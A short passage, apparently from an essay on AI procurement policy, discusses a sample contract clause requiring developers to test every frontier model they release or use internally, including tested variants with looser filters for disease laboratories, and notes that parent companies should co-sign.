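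A vendor might also sell a well-tested model to the government and an untested one to everyone else. The sample clause addresses this by covering every frontier model the developer releases or uses internally in certain ways. The developer would then have a reason to let a small subsidiary sign the contract, so the agency should require the parent company to sign too. The State Department similarly required every company in a bidding team to belong to the Association.

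The clause allows legitimate differences between versions. A laboratory that studies dangerous diseases may need a model with looser filters, and the developer could supply one if it tested the model and reported the results.

The developer could also refuse to sign and give up the government's business, just as the American parent of the Swiss embassy's guard company was prepared to lose the embassy contract. A company that earns less than 1 per cent of its revenue from a contract could afford to do this, unless other large customers were asking for the same tests.
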